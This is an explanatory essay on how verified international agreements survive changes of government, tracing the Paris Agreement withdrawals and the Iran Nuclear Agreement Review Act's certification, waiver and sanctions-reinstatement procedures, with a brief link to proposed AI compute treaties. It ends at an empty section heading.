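# How verified international agreements survive changes of government: periodic certification, reinstated sanctions and limits on AI compute

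## Why agreements fail when governments change

In a verified international agreement, states accept limits on their actions, most often involving weapons, and inspectors or instruments gather evidence on whether they comply. The limits usually have to hold for decades, but the governments that sign last a few years, and a successor may want to leave. States have tried two devices to address this problem. Periodic certification requires a domestic authority (in the United States, usually the president) to declare at fixed intervals that the agreement still meets stated conditions. The other device is a fast procedure for restoring sanctions if the agreement stops working. Both were developed in arms control and trade policy. They are now relevant to artificial intelligence because researchers have proposed treaties that cap compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems.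 Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, works from a deliberately pessimistic scenario in which the great powers in such a treaty face few material penalties for breaking it and comply mainly to protect their reputations.

### A promise about somebody else's conduct

Turnover is a change in who controls the executive or legislature of a state that is party to an agreement. Under international law, a treaty binds the state, so a new government inherits its obligations. But most modern agreements contain a withdrawal clause, as the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2018) points out, so the new government also inherits the right to withdraw. A president who signs a twenty-year agreement can vouch for compliance only until the end of the current term, and can only predict what successors who have not yet been elected will do.

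Before signing, a state also estimates whether its partner's next government will keep the agreement. Suppose a state is to dismantle an enrichment plant in return for ten years of trade, and it sees an even chance that its partner's election at the end of year three will bring in a government that withdraws. It can expect three years of trade plus half of the remaining seven, or six and a half years on average. So it dismantles less, or keeps the parts in storage. The agreement is therefore worth less from the start, even if the next government would have kept it.

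Leaving out the exit clause would probably make things worse. Finke argues that states whose view of a risk may shift quickly will want a plausible way out before they join, and that a state with too little freedom inside an agreement is more likely to violate it. Better drafting may not help much either. *Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, examines whether features of 128 arms control agreements explain why some states sign but never ratify. Neither the number of verification mechanisms nor the presence of dispute procedures had a statistically significant relationship with the gap between signing and ratification. The researchers suspect domestic politics, and note that a change of government becomes more likely the longer ratification takes. They base this suspicion on earlier literature and individual cases, since a null result on treaty design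 cannot identify the cause.

### Four forms of undertaking, and who can end them

How easily a successor can leave depends partly on the form of the promise. United States law has four main ones.

| Form | How the United States enters | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present consent, then the president ratifies | In modern practice the president alone; the courts have never settled the point |
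| Agreement approved by statute | Congress authorises it by law, before or after the president concludes it | Depends on the statute; presidents have also ended some alone |
| Executive agreement | The president concludes it on his own constitutional authority | The president alone |
| Political commitment | The president gives an undertaking without legal force | The president alone, at any time, without breaching international law |

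Political commitments (the bottom row) are important despite their modest legal status, because the Obama administration treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as one.

The top row is the contested one. The Constitution says how to make treaties but not how to end them. According to the Congressional Research Service, nineteenth-century presidents consistently ended treaties together with Congress or the Senate. Around 1900 presidents began to act alone, which eventually became the norm. When President Carter ended the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. They won in the district court but lost on appeal. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without a majority opinion. Four justices thought the political branches should settle the dispute, and a fifth thought the case was premature until the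 Senate had formally objected. A later suit by 32 House members, over President George W. Bush's exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, failed in the district court on similar grounds.

According to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, the mainstream view today is that a president may unilaterally withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty if international law permits the exit and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor a statute limits it. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, disagrees and proposes a "mirror image" rule, under which leaving a treaty would need the same kind of approval as joining it. No court has squarely adopted this rule, and *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) calls it compelling but untested.

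Congress could try to stop presidents from withdrawing from an agreement by passing a law. It did so for NATO in 2023, as the law professor Curtis Bradley told Volcovici (2026) in *Trump withdrawal from bedrock UN climate treaty raises legal questions*. Such a law has some support in Justice Robert Jackson's much-cited opinion in a 1952 case, under which a president's power is weakest when he acts against the expressed will of Congress. Executive branch lawyers disagree. When Congress required four months' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over members' territory, the Justice Department said the waiting period interfered with the president's exclusive authority. Nevitt and Patel doubt that judges would ever decide such a dispute. A foreign government would be unwise to rely heavily on a law like the NATO one until it has been tested.

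If Congress passed a law to carry out an agreement, a president who leaves the agreement cannot repeal that law. It stays in force until Congress changes it or it ends under its own terms.

### The Paris Agreement, 2016 to 2026

The Paris Agreement on climate change shows what happens when a new government faces neither a certification procedure nor a penalty. The agreement commits countries to make national plans for cutting emissions and, according to C2ES's *Paris Climate Agreement Q&A* (2021), sets up mechanisms to hold them accountable. President Obama joined without asking the Senate for approval. His administration called Paris an executive agreement and never publicly specified which authority it relied on.

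President Obama signed the instrument of acceptance for the Paris Agreement on 29 August 2016, and the agreement entered into force that November. President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that he would leave. Under Article 28, a party could give notice only three years after the agreement took effect for it, and withdrawal took another year. The exit became final on 4 November 2020, the day after the election Trump lost. On 20 January 2021 President Biden signed the White House's one-sentence *Acceptance on Behalf of the United States of America* (2021). UNFCCC's *UN Welcomes US Announcement to Rejoin Paris Agreement* (2021) reports that membership resumed on 19 February. The United States had been out for 107 days.

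The second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement was faster because the three-year bar on leaving had already expired. The United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2025) records a withdrawal on 27 January 2025, to take effect exactly one year later. It took effect as scheduled, and *So long, Paris* (Schonhardt, 2026) reports that the United States is the only country to have left the agreement and has now done so twice.

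During those ten years, no American official had to find that the agreement was working, or that it had failed, before the United States stayed in or left. No other party held back a benefit that the United States would miss. A country that leaves loses its vote but can still attend as an observer. The only obstacle to leaving was the required wait, which took up nearly a whole presidential term in the first exit. A one-year notice period is a much weaker obstacle to a president who files in his first week.

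Senate consent would not have changed this. The Senate approved the parent treaty of Paris, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, without opposition in 1992. The United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026) records the American withdrawal from the convention on 27 February 2026, with effect a year later, under a clause that closely matches the one in Paris. The treaty form may, however, complicate rejoining. According to Just Security, the 1992 consent still authorises a future president to rejoin, but some experts cited in Scientific American believe that consent lapses with departure. In Inside Climate News's *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties*, the climate lawyer Michael Gerrard says that both the exit and the return remain legally unsettled. Paris is open only to members of the convention, so once the withdrawal from the convention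 takes effect, a president can no longer return to Paris with one signature. The president would first have to rejoin the convention, which takes 90 days, and then Paris, which takes 30.

Nevitt and Patel conclude that neither allies nor adversaries can rely on American commitments that may disappear with each administration.

### The parts of the mechanism

Periodic certification and reinstated sanctions are meant to give a new government reasons to stay in an agreement and the other side reasons to comply. Suppose one state gives up part of a weapons programme and the United States lifts sanctions in exchange. That state fears that a US election will end the sanctions relief. People in Washington fear that the state will cheat, especially the members of Congress who disliked the deal from the start.

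Verification means gathering evidence, through inspectors or instruments, on whether a party keeps its commitments. It mainly reassures Washington, but it also gives the state under restrictions a record to cite if a new administration alleges a breach.

A review period is a fixed time in which the legislature may examine the agreement before any benefits begin. It reassures sceptics in Congress but makes the restrained state wait somewhat longer for those benefits. It also depends on Congress knowing that the agreement exists, which it may not. *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements* (Anderson, 2026) describes a suit over executive agreements and nonbinding undertakings that the government allegedly failed to disclose as statute requires. On 31 August 2026 a federal court rejected most of the government's motion to dismiss the suit.

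Certification is a formal statement by a domestic authority, due at fixed intervals once sanctions relief has begun, that the stated conditions for continuing are met. Refusing or failing to make it is called decertification. The procedure reassures Congress that an official must review the evidence and sign. But certification is a requirement of domestic law, so decertification does not necessarily end the international agreement. When President Trump declined to certify the Iran deal in October 2017, the United States remained a participant and the sanctions stayed lifted.

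An agreement's default rule determines what happens to it if nobody acts by a deadline. Drafters can reverse the political odds by changing this rule, because it decides which side needs a majority. If the agreement continues by default, its opponents need a majority to end it, and deadlock in Washington gives the restrained state some reassurance. If the agreement lapses by default, its supporters need a majority to keep it, and deadlock helps its opponents.

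A waiver is a president's temporary suspension of a sanction while the law imposing it stays in force. Congress likes waivers because they keep pressure on the restrained state, but they give that state only temporary relief. Under the Iran sanctions laws, each waiver lasted between 120 days and a year, depending on the statute.

Reinstatement means restoring sanctions or other measures that a government suspended under an agreement. When sanctions relief depends on a waiver, the US president can reinstate the sanctions without a vote by letting the waiver expire. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* explains that when Congress let the president choose whether to waive sanctions, it also gave him authority to re-impose them. This authority makes the threat of reinstatement credible to a state that might cheat. It also alarms a state that has not cheated,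 because a hostile successor could reinstate sanctions even if there had been no breach.

Most of these parts protect the side that grants the relief. The inspectors' record protects the restrained state, as does the default rule if it was drafted in that state's favor.

### Why Congress cannot undo an executive act by its own vote

A foreign government worried about Congress needs to know how hard it is for Congress to block a president. Until 1983 it could be quite easy, because Congress had written "legislative vetoes" into its laws. These clauses let one or both houses cancel an executive decision by a simple vote, and hundreds of statutes contained them by the early 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha*.

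A deportation case ended the practice. Jagdish Rai Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired in 1972. An immigration judge suspended his deportation in 1974. Under the statute, either house of Congress could overrule the suspension by resolution before the end of its next session. If neither did, the Attorney General had to cancel the deportation proceedings, so the default favoured Chadha. On 16 December 1975, three days before the session ended, the House passed a resolution against him and five others without a debate, a recorded vote or a printed text.

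In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a vote by one house of Congress to overturn the Attorney General's suspension of a deportation was a legislative act, because it changed a person's legal position, which Congress could otherwise have done only by passing a law. The Constitution therefore required both houses to pass the measure and present it to the president, whose veto could be overridden only by two-thirds of each house. The Court struck out the clause that allowed the one-house vote but left the rest of the section in force, so the Attorney General kept the power to suspend deportations and Congress lost its check on that power.

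Congress then rewrote several statutes to replace one-house and two-house votes with joint resolutions that go to the president, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's manual of House procedure. Under these statutes, Congress can block an executive action by passing a joint resolution of disapproval, but the president can veto the resolution. Congress can attach rules that guarantee a quick vote, known as an expedited procedure, but no procedural rule removes the veto.

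The voting rules heavily favour the president. If every member votes, overriding his veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so he can keep his agreement with the support of only 34 senators. The same number could have defeated the agreement if he had submitted it as a treaty. Congress can put the burden on the president by passing a law that withholds the agreement's benefits until a joint resolution approves it, but a president must sign that law or Congress must override his veto.

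### Which branch has changed hands

A change of executive is the more dangerous kind of turnover because a new president can end an executive agreement or a political commitment alone, and in practice a treaty too. He can also withhold a certificate or let a waiver lapse.

A newly hostile Congress has a much harder time ending an agreement that the president supports. It can refuse money or new legislation, but to end the agreement outright it generally needs a veto-proof majority, which is rare. In 1986, Congress overrode President Reagan's veto to pass the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which directed the government to terminate an air services agreement with South Africa, and the administration complied. When both branches change hands together, the new majority can also repeal the implementing laws, which a president can't do alone.

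The same rules limit a Congress that wants to stop a new president from leaving an agreement. It can pass a law against withdrawal, but the new president can veto it. Congress should therefore pass the law while the president who made the agreement is still in office to sign it.

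## What the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act requires

In 2015 Congress passed a law about an agreement while the president negotiating it was still in office. The *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* (Public Law 114-17) passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1 and the House by 400 to 25, and took effect on 22 May. Less than two months later, the United States, Iran and five other countries (Britain, China, France, Germany and Russia) announced their nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions.

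The Act's sponsors argued for it mostly by pointing to what President Obama might do. Congress had written many of the sanctions into law, but those laws let the president waive them. Senator Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, introduced the bill. He said in the committee's *Corker Opens Senate Debate on Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* that without it, nothing would stop a president from immediately waiving the sanctions and carrying out a deal alone. In a Senate speech on 28 April, printed in the Congressional Record (2015), a supporter similarly argued that Congress should oversee the deal because the president would have to set aside sanctions that Congress had imposed. Corker also hoped that the review would help American negotiators win further concessions from Iran, according to the committee's *Corker's Bipartisan Iran Nuclear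 Agreement Review Act Becomes Law*. Obama at first threatened a veto, then dropped the threat as support for the bill grew in both parties.

The Act covers any agreement "related to the nuclear program of Iran" that commits the United States to act, whatever its legal form, so a president can't avoid review by calling the agreement a political commitment. The Act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026), so it also applies to later agreements with Iran.

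But the Act doesn't define what makes an agreement "related to" the nuclear programme, a gap that became important in 2026. If Iran only promises to negotiate limits later, for example, the Congressional Research Service thinks a president could argue that there is nothing to submit yet. A president who submits nothing can waive sanctions without waiting for a review and doesn't have to send Congress compliance reports under the Act. Congress also can't use the Act's fast procedure for restoring sanctions.

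### The sequence and its deadlines

| Stage | Deadline | What Congress can do | Expedited procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | 5 days after the agreement | Receive the text and supporting documents | None |
| Review period | 30 days (60 in summer 2015) | Approve, disapprove or do nothing | None |
| Extension after a vote to disapprove | Up to 12 days for a veto, then 10 more | Override the veto | None |
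| Compliance report | Every 180 days | Read it | None |
| Certification | At least every 90 days | If no certificate arrives, take up a reinstatement bill | Yes |
| Report of possible breach | 10 days to report, 30 more to decide | If the president finds an uncured material breach, take up a reinstatement bill | Yes |

All the deadlines in the table are in calendar days. Within five days of reaching an agreement, the president must send Congress the full text with its annexes and side agreements, and certify that the agreement meets American non-proliferation objectives and does not jeopardise national security. The submission must also include the secretary of state's assessment of how well the United States will be able to verify Iran's compliance.

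In the verification assessment, the secretary must assume that Iran could use every means the agreement does not expressly prohibit to hide violations, and could depart from standard practice to obstruct inspectors. The secretary must also judge whether the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, has the access, money, staff and authority to verify compliance.

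In *More Harmful than Helpful* (2015), Edward Levine called the five-day deadline for a verification report in Corker's original bill unrealistic. Levine had spent more than 14 years on the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In his experience, a cogent report would take five weeks with luck, and nobody could finish one early because negotiators tend to settle the verification terms last. The final Act kept the five-day deadline.

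The review period normally lasts 30 days. Congress doubled it to 60 for any agreement submitted between 10 July and 7 September 2015, apparently to allow for its August recess. From the time an agreement is reached until the review ends, the president may not use it to waive, suspend or reduce any statutory sanction on Iran, except for relief under an interim deal of November 2013. If both houses vote to disapprove the agreement, the ban continues for up to 12 days while the president considers a veto, and for another 10 days after a veto. The longest possible wait after submission is therefore 52 days, or 82 days for an agreement submitted in the summer of 2015.

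The review can end in three ways. If Congress enacts a joint resolution of approval, sanctions relief may begin immediately. If it enacts a joint resolution of disapproval, the president may not grant the relief. If it does neither, relief may begin when the review period ends. This default favours the agreement because its opponents need enough votes to enact a resolution of disapproval.

A resolution of disapproval would stop the sanctions relief without cancelling the agreement. In practice the difference would be small. In *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran*, a Congressional Research Service report, Heitshusen and Beth (2015) expected that Iran would almost certainly abandon a deal that no longer brought it relief. The effect of a resolution enacted after the review period is less clear. The Act lets relief go ahead if "following the period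 for review" Congress has enacted no resolution. Levine asked whether a resolution passed a month or a decade later would undo relief already granted, but the drafters kept the wording he questioned.

### Which votes get the fast procedure

People often describe the Act as if it guaranteed a vote on the agreement itself. When it became law, Corker said that "lawmakers will have a vote". In June 2026 Senator Lindsey Graham said that any nuclear deal with Iran would go to Congress "for review and a vote", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say*. Semafor's *Can the US waive sanctions on Iranian oil* says the Act requires presidents to submit such agreements for approval. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet goes further in *11 yıl önce yürürlüğe giren yasa İran-ABD anlaşmasını engelleyebilir*, reporting that the Act requires formal debates and votes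 in both chambers.

The statute contradicts these accounts, stating that it "does not require a vote by Congress for the agreement to commence". Heitshusen and Beth add that it creates no special procedure for a resolution of approval or disapproval, so each chamber has to consider either one under its ordinary rules. The Congressional Research Service repeated this reading in 2026. The expedited procedure applies only at a later stage, to the bill to reinstate sanctions.

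This makes a large difference in the Senate, where debate on most questions has no time limit and ending it takes three-fifths of the members, normally 60 votes. A resolution of disapproval may have to clear that threshold twice, once to bring it to the floor and once to reach a final vote. The final vote needs only a majority. Senator Tim Kaine, who says he helped write the Act, also said that a resolution would need 60 votes in practice, in Jewish Insider's *Some senators say Iran deal can skip Congress — for now* (2026). So 41 senators can block a resolution before the president has to veto it.

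### What the president certifies every 90 days

Once the review period is over, the president must decide at least every 90 days whether he can certify four things:

1. Iran is fully, transparently and verifiably implementing the agreement.
2. Iran has not committed a material breach, or has cured any that it committed.
3. Iran has taken no action, covert or otherwise, that could significantly advance a nuclear weapons programme.
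4. Suspending the sanctions is "appropriate and proportionate" to the verifiable steps Iran has taken towards ending its illicit nuclear programme, and is vital to the national security interests of the United States.

The first three conditions are broadly factual, since they concern what Iran has done, and inspectors or intelligence agencies can find evidence for or against them. They still leave some room for interpretation. The IAEA reports what its inspectors find, but each government decides for itself whether Iran has complied, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Decision to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* explains. Levine also saw a problem in the third condition, because research on better centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, might "significantly advance" a weapons programme even if the agreement permitted it.

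The fourth condition requires the president to judge whether the bargain is a good one. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the U.S. Compliance Certification and Why It Matters* calls proportionality a subjective judgement with no basis in the nuclear deal. Nothing Iran did under the deal could guarantee that a future American president would find the exchange proportionate. The standard is also demanding, because the relief must be proportionate to steps towards "terminating" an illicit programme, while the deal set limits on a programme that continued. Two presidents could read the same inspection reports and reach opposite conclusions. President Trump relied on this condition when he refused to certify in October 2017.

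The Act makes it easy for a president to refuse certification. It requires him to determine whether he "is able to certify" and to send the certificate only if he is. According to a note by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he can let the 90 days pass without giving a reason. The Arms Control Association says it is also unclear whether the Act requires a president who withholds the certificate to give Congress any evidence. Congress and Iran therefore can't tell from a refusal alone whether inspectors have caught Iran cheating or the president dislikes the deal.

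The original bill would have left even more room to refuse certification. It required the president to certify that Iran had not directly supported or carried out terrorism against any American person or company, although the negotiations did not cover terrorism. Levine warned that a bomb outside the Beirut branch of an American bank could block the certificate even if Iran was keeping every nuclear commitment. Congress dropped terrorism from the certification but kept it in the 180-day report, which also covers ballistic missiles, money laundering and human rights. Heitshusen and Beth note that this report triggers no procedure in Congress.

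### Reports of a breach

Between certificates, the president must also, within 10 days of receiving it, give the congressional committees any credible and accurate information about a potentially significant breach. He then has 30 days to determine whether the breach is material and whether Iran has cured it. The fast procedure opens only if he finds a material breach that Iran has not cured.

The Act counts a failure to perform as a material breach if it substantially helps Iran's nuclear programme, shortens the time Iran would need to build a weapon, or departs from or undermines the purposes of the agreement. It calls any lesser failure "noncompliance". Levine objected that the first test refers to Iran's nuclear programme rather than its weapons programme, so a breach that helped only civilian power stations could qualify. The last test is also vague.

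The opportunity to cure a breach gives a state a chance to correct small violations. In 2016 the IAEA twice found that Iran had more heavy water, a material used in some reactors, than the 130 tonnes the deal allowed. Both times Iran returned to the limit by exporting the excess.

Reporting a breach without evidence is harder than refusing to certify. According to the Congressional Research Service, a breach report has to concern the nuclear commitments in the deal, and the other parties would almost certainly ask whether the IAEA had found the same breach. A president who wants to start the fast procedure without much evidence would therefore do better to withhold certification.

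### The reinstatement bill

If the president does not certify, or finds an uncured material breach, party leaders in Congress have 60 days to introduce a bill that restores the sanctions. The Act sets the bill's title ("A bill reinstating statutory sanctions imposed with respect to Iran") and its whole text, except for one blank for the names of the laws whose sanctions it reinstates. The bill also bars the government from granting further relief under the agreement or helping to release funds to Iran.

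Congress may choose which of the suspended sanctions to restore, but it can't add new ones. It also can't use the bill as a conditional threat. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concluded that the bill's fixed wording doesn't allow a future start date, which would give Iran time to change course.

Only a majority or minority leader of the House or Senate, or a leader's designee, may introduce the bill. All four leaders would have to decline to introduce it to keep it off the floor, because a bill that passes one house gets the fast procedure in the other.

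Once a leader introduces the bill, it moves quickly:

- **Committee.** Each committee has 10 legislative days in the House, or 10 session days in the Senate, to report the bill. After that it goes forward anyway.
- **House floor.** From the third legislative day afterwards, the House can vote to take up the bill. Debate lasts two hours.
- **Senate floor.** A simple majority can take up the bill without debate on whether to do so. Debate on the bill itself lasts at most 10 hours, and the final vote follows immediately.

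Neither house can amend the bill. The time limits also remove the 60-vote threshold in the Senate, so a simple majority can pass it. Levine thought the procedure in the original bill unfairly favoured passage. The Senate can vote again on taking up the bill after an earlier attempt has failed, an unusual feature that survived from the original. The House gets only one such vote for each agreement, and Heitshusen and Beth were unsure whether a later, different breach would allow another.

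The president can still veto the bill, and the Act limits Senate debate on the veto to 10 hours. Each chamber can still change its own procedures, including those in the Act.

### What the Act leaves to the president

Congress can use the fast procedure only if the president fails to certify or finds an uncured material breach. If he certifies every 90 days and finds no such breach, members who disagree have only the ordinary procedure, even if inspectors have reported a violation. They need 60 votes in the Senate, and more if he vetoes the bill.

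A president who wants to end the deal does not need the fast procedure, because he can restore the sanctions himself. Certification and waivers run on different schedules, and he decides on each separately. He can withhold certification and keep renewing the waivers, which the Congressional Research Service's *Options to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2017) lists as an alternative scenario. The Act also does not prevent him from certifying that Iran is complying and then letting the waivers lapse.

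The fast procedure is therefore most likely to change the outcome when a president refuses to certify, leaves the sanctions suspended and is willing to sign a reinstatement bill. In that case 51 senators can pass a bill that would normally need 60 votes. The president can hand the decision to Congress and share responsibility for ending the deal.

The Act offers no comparable help to a Congress that wants to keep an agreement. It provides no fast-track bill for continuing sanctions relief, and it does not require the president to renew a waiver or stay in the agreement. Apart from its limits on sanctions relief, it expressly leaves the president's authority over executive agreements unchanged.

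Reinstatement under the Act would also last longer than the relief it replaced. If a president only lets a waiver lapse, a successor can in principle revive the deal by issuing a new one. But the Congressional Research Service reads the Act as preventing any president from waiving sanctions that Congress has reinstated through the fast procedure, so a successor would need a new law to restore the relief. A single bill, passed by simple majorities and signed by a president hostile to the deal, could therefore bind later presidents, which the deal itself could not do.

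### Why critics thought it unsuited to diplomacy

Levine's main objection was that the review gave Congress no new power, since Congress can already pass a law to undo an international agreement whenever it has the votes. He thought the review period would delay American compliance and remind other governments that the United States might not keep its word. Hardliners in Tehran could use it to argue against negotiating at all, and the other powers might drop their own sanctions if the talks failed and they blamed Washington. The *Memo* from NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, also warned that the bill would delay any deal and weaken the American negotiators.

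The final text met some of these objections. Congress removed the terrorism condition, cut the normal review period from 60 days to 30, and gave the president 30 days instead of 10 to decide whether a breach was material. Levine's prediction about the talks was too pessimistic, since the parties concluded their deal within two months of the Act's passage. Corker's claim about leverage remains unproven, because nobody can know what Iran would have conceded without the Act.

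The delay remained, however, and it mainly affects the state waiting for relief. The Act allows five days for submission and 30 for review, so Iran may have to wait 35 days for any statutory relief even if nobody in Congress objects. The wait is more of a problem when the agreement is meant to stop a war and each side expects the other to act at once. Tess Bridgeman, a former legal adviser in the Obama White House, called for the Act's repeal in Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* (2026), even though a president of the other party was by then negotiating with Iran.

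## The Iran review act in use: 2015, 2017 to 2018 and 2026

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran gave up much of its equipment for enriching uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90. Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. According to Just Security, it shipped out 98 per cent of its existing stock and poured concrete into the core of its only reactor that could make weapons-grade plutonium. IAEA inspectors monitored the enrichment plants continuously and tracked uranium from the mine onwards. They could also ask to enter undeclared sites, and any dispute over access had to be settled within 24 days.

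In January 2016, after inspectors had verified Iran's first steps, the United States and the European Union suspended their nuclear-related secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies for dealing with Iran. American companies could still do almost no business in Iran. Many foreign companies also stayed away, partly because they feared the sanctions would return, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *The U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). The relief was therefore worth less to Iran than its terms suggested, even while the president who granted it was in office.

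### 2015: a majority two votes short

President Obama submitted the deal to Congress on 19 July 2015. Congress had 60 days, until 17 September, to enact a resolution of disapproval. Republicans controlled both houses and opposed the deal almost unanimously.

| Date (September 2015) | Chamber | Question | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | House | Declare that Obama had not submitted all the required documents | 245–186 | Passed |
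| 10 | Senate | End debate on disapproval | 58–42 | Failed |
| 11 | House | Approve the deal | 162–269 | Failed |
| 11 | House | Bar sanctions relief until January 2017 | 247–186 | Passed, but the Senate never took it up |
| 15 | Senate | End debate on disapproval | 58–42 | Failed |
| 17 | Senate | End debate on disapproval | 56–42 | Failed |

Four Democratic senators, including Chuck Schumer, joined all 54 Republicans in supporting the resolution. Their 58 votes were a majority, but ending debate took 60. The other 42 senators filibustered the resolution, according to Semafor, so it never reached a final vote and Obama never had to veto it.

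The House didn't vote on disapproval. Conservatives there argued that the review period had not begun, because Obama had not handed over two arrangements between Iran and the IAEA on how inspectors would examine Iran's past weapons research. The administration replied that it didn't have those documents. The House declared the submission incomplete, but its declaration had no legal effect, and the review period ended on schedule. In 2026 a president again submitted an Iran agreement without its side documents.

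The deal survived because the Act let sanctions relief begin unless Congress blocked it. If the Act had required Congress to approve the deal first, supporters would have needed 60 Senate votes to end debate, and they had 42. Approving it as a treaty would have required 67.

Some senators blame this narrow base for the US withdrawal. Mike Rounds, a Republican, told Jewish Insider in 2026 that the deal was "torn apart" because it could not meet the standard for a treaty. His colleague James Lankford said that Obama could make an executive agreement, "but the next president just turns it off". Legally, though, Senate consent would have given the deal little protection, since modern presidents have also withdrawn from treaties on their own authority. Wider support in 2015 might have made leaving politically harder, but nobody can test this.

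### 2017: two certificates, then a refusal

President Trump had campaigned against the deal but certified it on 18 April and 17 July 2017. The Arms Control Association described him as reluctant. The day after the July certification, General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that Iran appeared to be complying. On 21 July the chair of the Joint Commission, the body through which the parties oversaw the deal, welcomed Iran's "continued adherence to its nuclear-related commitments". Four days later Trump told the Wall Street Journal that he would be "surprised" if Iran were in compliance by the next deadline. The Arms Control Association objected that he was prejudging a question that inspectors had not yet answered.

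On 13 October, Trump announced that he would not issue the next certificate, due two days later. In his speech he accused Iran of "multiple violations", as the law firm Skadden recorded. His example was the excess heavy water of 2016, which Iran had already exported. He formally based the refusal on the Act's fourth condition, that the sanctions relief be proportionate to what Iran had done. He could therefore refuse without reporting a material breach to Congress or contradicting the IAEA, which was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits.

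His refusal opened a 60-day period in which Congress could fast-track a bill to reinstate the sanctions. Republicans held both houses, but no leader introduced such a bill, and the period expired in mid-December. The law firm Skadden had doubted from the start that Congress had much interest in restoring the old sanctions.

Trump had instead asked Congress to fix what he saw as the deal's flaws, and the Republican senators Bob Corker and Tom Cotton published a framework for doing so. Several of the deal's limits on Iran were due to expire. Under the senators' plan, American sanctions would return whenever Iran crossed certain nuclear thresholds, even after the corresponding limits had expired. Corker also considered adding rules on ballistic missiles and changing the certification requirement.

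This plan contained the changes the president had requested, but it went beyond the fixed text of the reinstatement bill and so could not use the fast procedure. It needed 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans had 52 seats. Britain, France and Germany, all parties to the deal, jointly reaffirmed their commitment to it, although they offered further measures on Iran's missiles. The plan never became law, and few members of Congress wanted the reinstatement bill, which was eligible for the fast procedure.

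### 2018: withdrawal through the waivers

After the refusal, Iran kept its sanctions relief because the waivers were still in force. Secretary of State Rex Tillerson had renewed them on 14 September 2017, a month before Trump's speech. The key waivers had to be renewed every 120 days, and Skadden told its clients that this schedule was "substantially more important" to the deal than certification.

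On 12 January 2018, the last possible day, Trump renewed the waivers again and said it would be the last time unless the European governments agreed to repair the deal. On 8 May, four days before the next deadline, he announced that the United States was withdrawing and ordered his administration to restore the sanctions. Companies had either 90 or 180 days to end their business with Iran, and the last sanctions returned in November.

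Trump needed no vote in Congress for this, and the Act did not require him to find that Iran had broken the deal. His power came from the older sanctions laws. *Four Thoughts on Denis McDonough's Letter to Senator Corker*, a Lawfare piece written while Obama was still negotiating, blamed Congress for its own predicament. It argued that a president could offer Iran relief only because Congress had written such broad waivers into its sanctions laws. Because the relief depended on those waivers, the next president could withdraw it.

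For 207 days, from 13 October 2017 to 8 May 2018, the United States refused to certify the deal but still carried out its side.

Because Congress did not pass the reinstatement bill, the Act's bar on later waivers never applied, and President Biden could have revived the relief after he took office in January 2021. His administration negotiated with Iran indirectly, but the United States never rejoined. In Just Security, Tess Bridgeman regrets this as a missed opportunity. By then Iran's nuclear programme had also changed.

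### Iran's enrichment after the withdrawal

Iran stayed within the deal's limits for about a year after Trump withdrew from the deal, then began to exceed them in steps. In July 2019 its stockpile of enriched uranium passed the 300-kilogram limit, and it enriched uranium to about 4.5 per cent, above the 3.67 per cent limit. It reached 20 per cent in January 2021 and 60 per cent that April. The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites.

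Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The IAEA estimates that about 42 kilograms of uranium at that level, if enriched further, could be enough for one bomb, so Iran's stock could have supplied about ten bombs. American officials estimated that under the deal Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. By 2024 their estimate was one or two weeks.

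The American withdrawal was not the only cause of Iran's increased enrichment. Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20 per cent after assassins killed a leading nuclear scientist in November 2020, and Iran announced the move to 60 per cent two days after an explosion at its Natanz plant. But Iran took these steps after it lost sanctions relief. While the relief lasted, inspectors found Iran within the enrichment limits.

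In February 2021 Iran also stopped applying the extra inspection rules it had accepted under the deal. Bridgeman writes that after the attacks of 2025 and 2026, the IAEA no longer had a continuous record of Iran's nuclear material. Anyone drafting a new agreement would first have to work out what nuclear material Iran still has.

### The June 2026 memorandum

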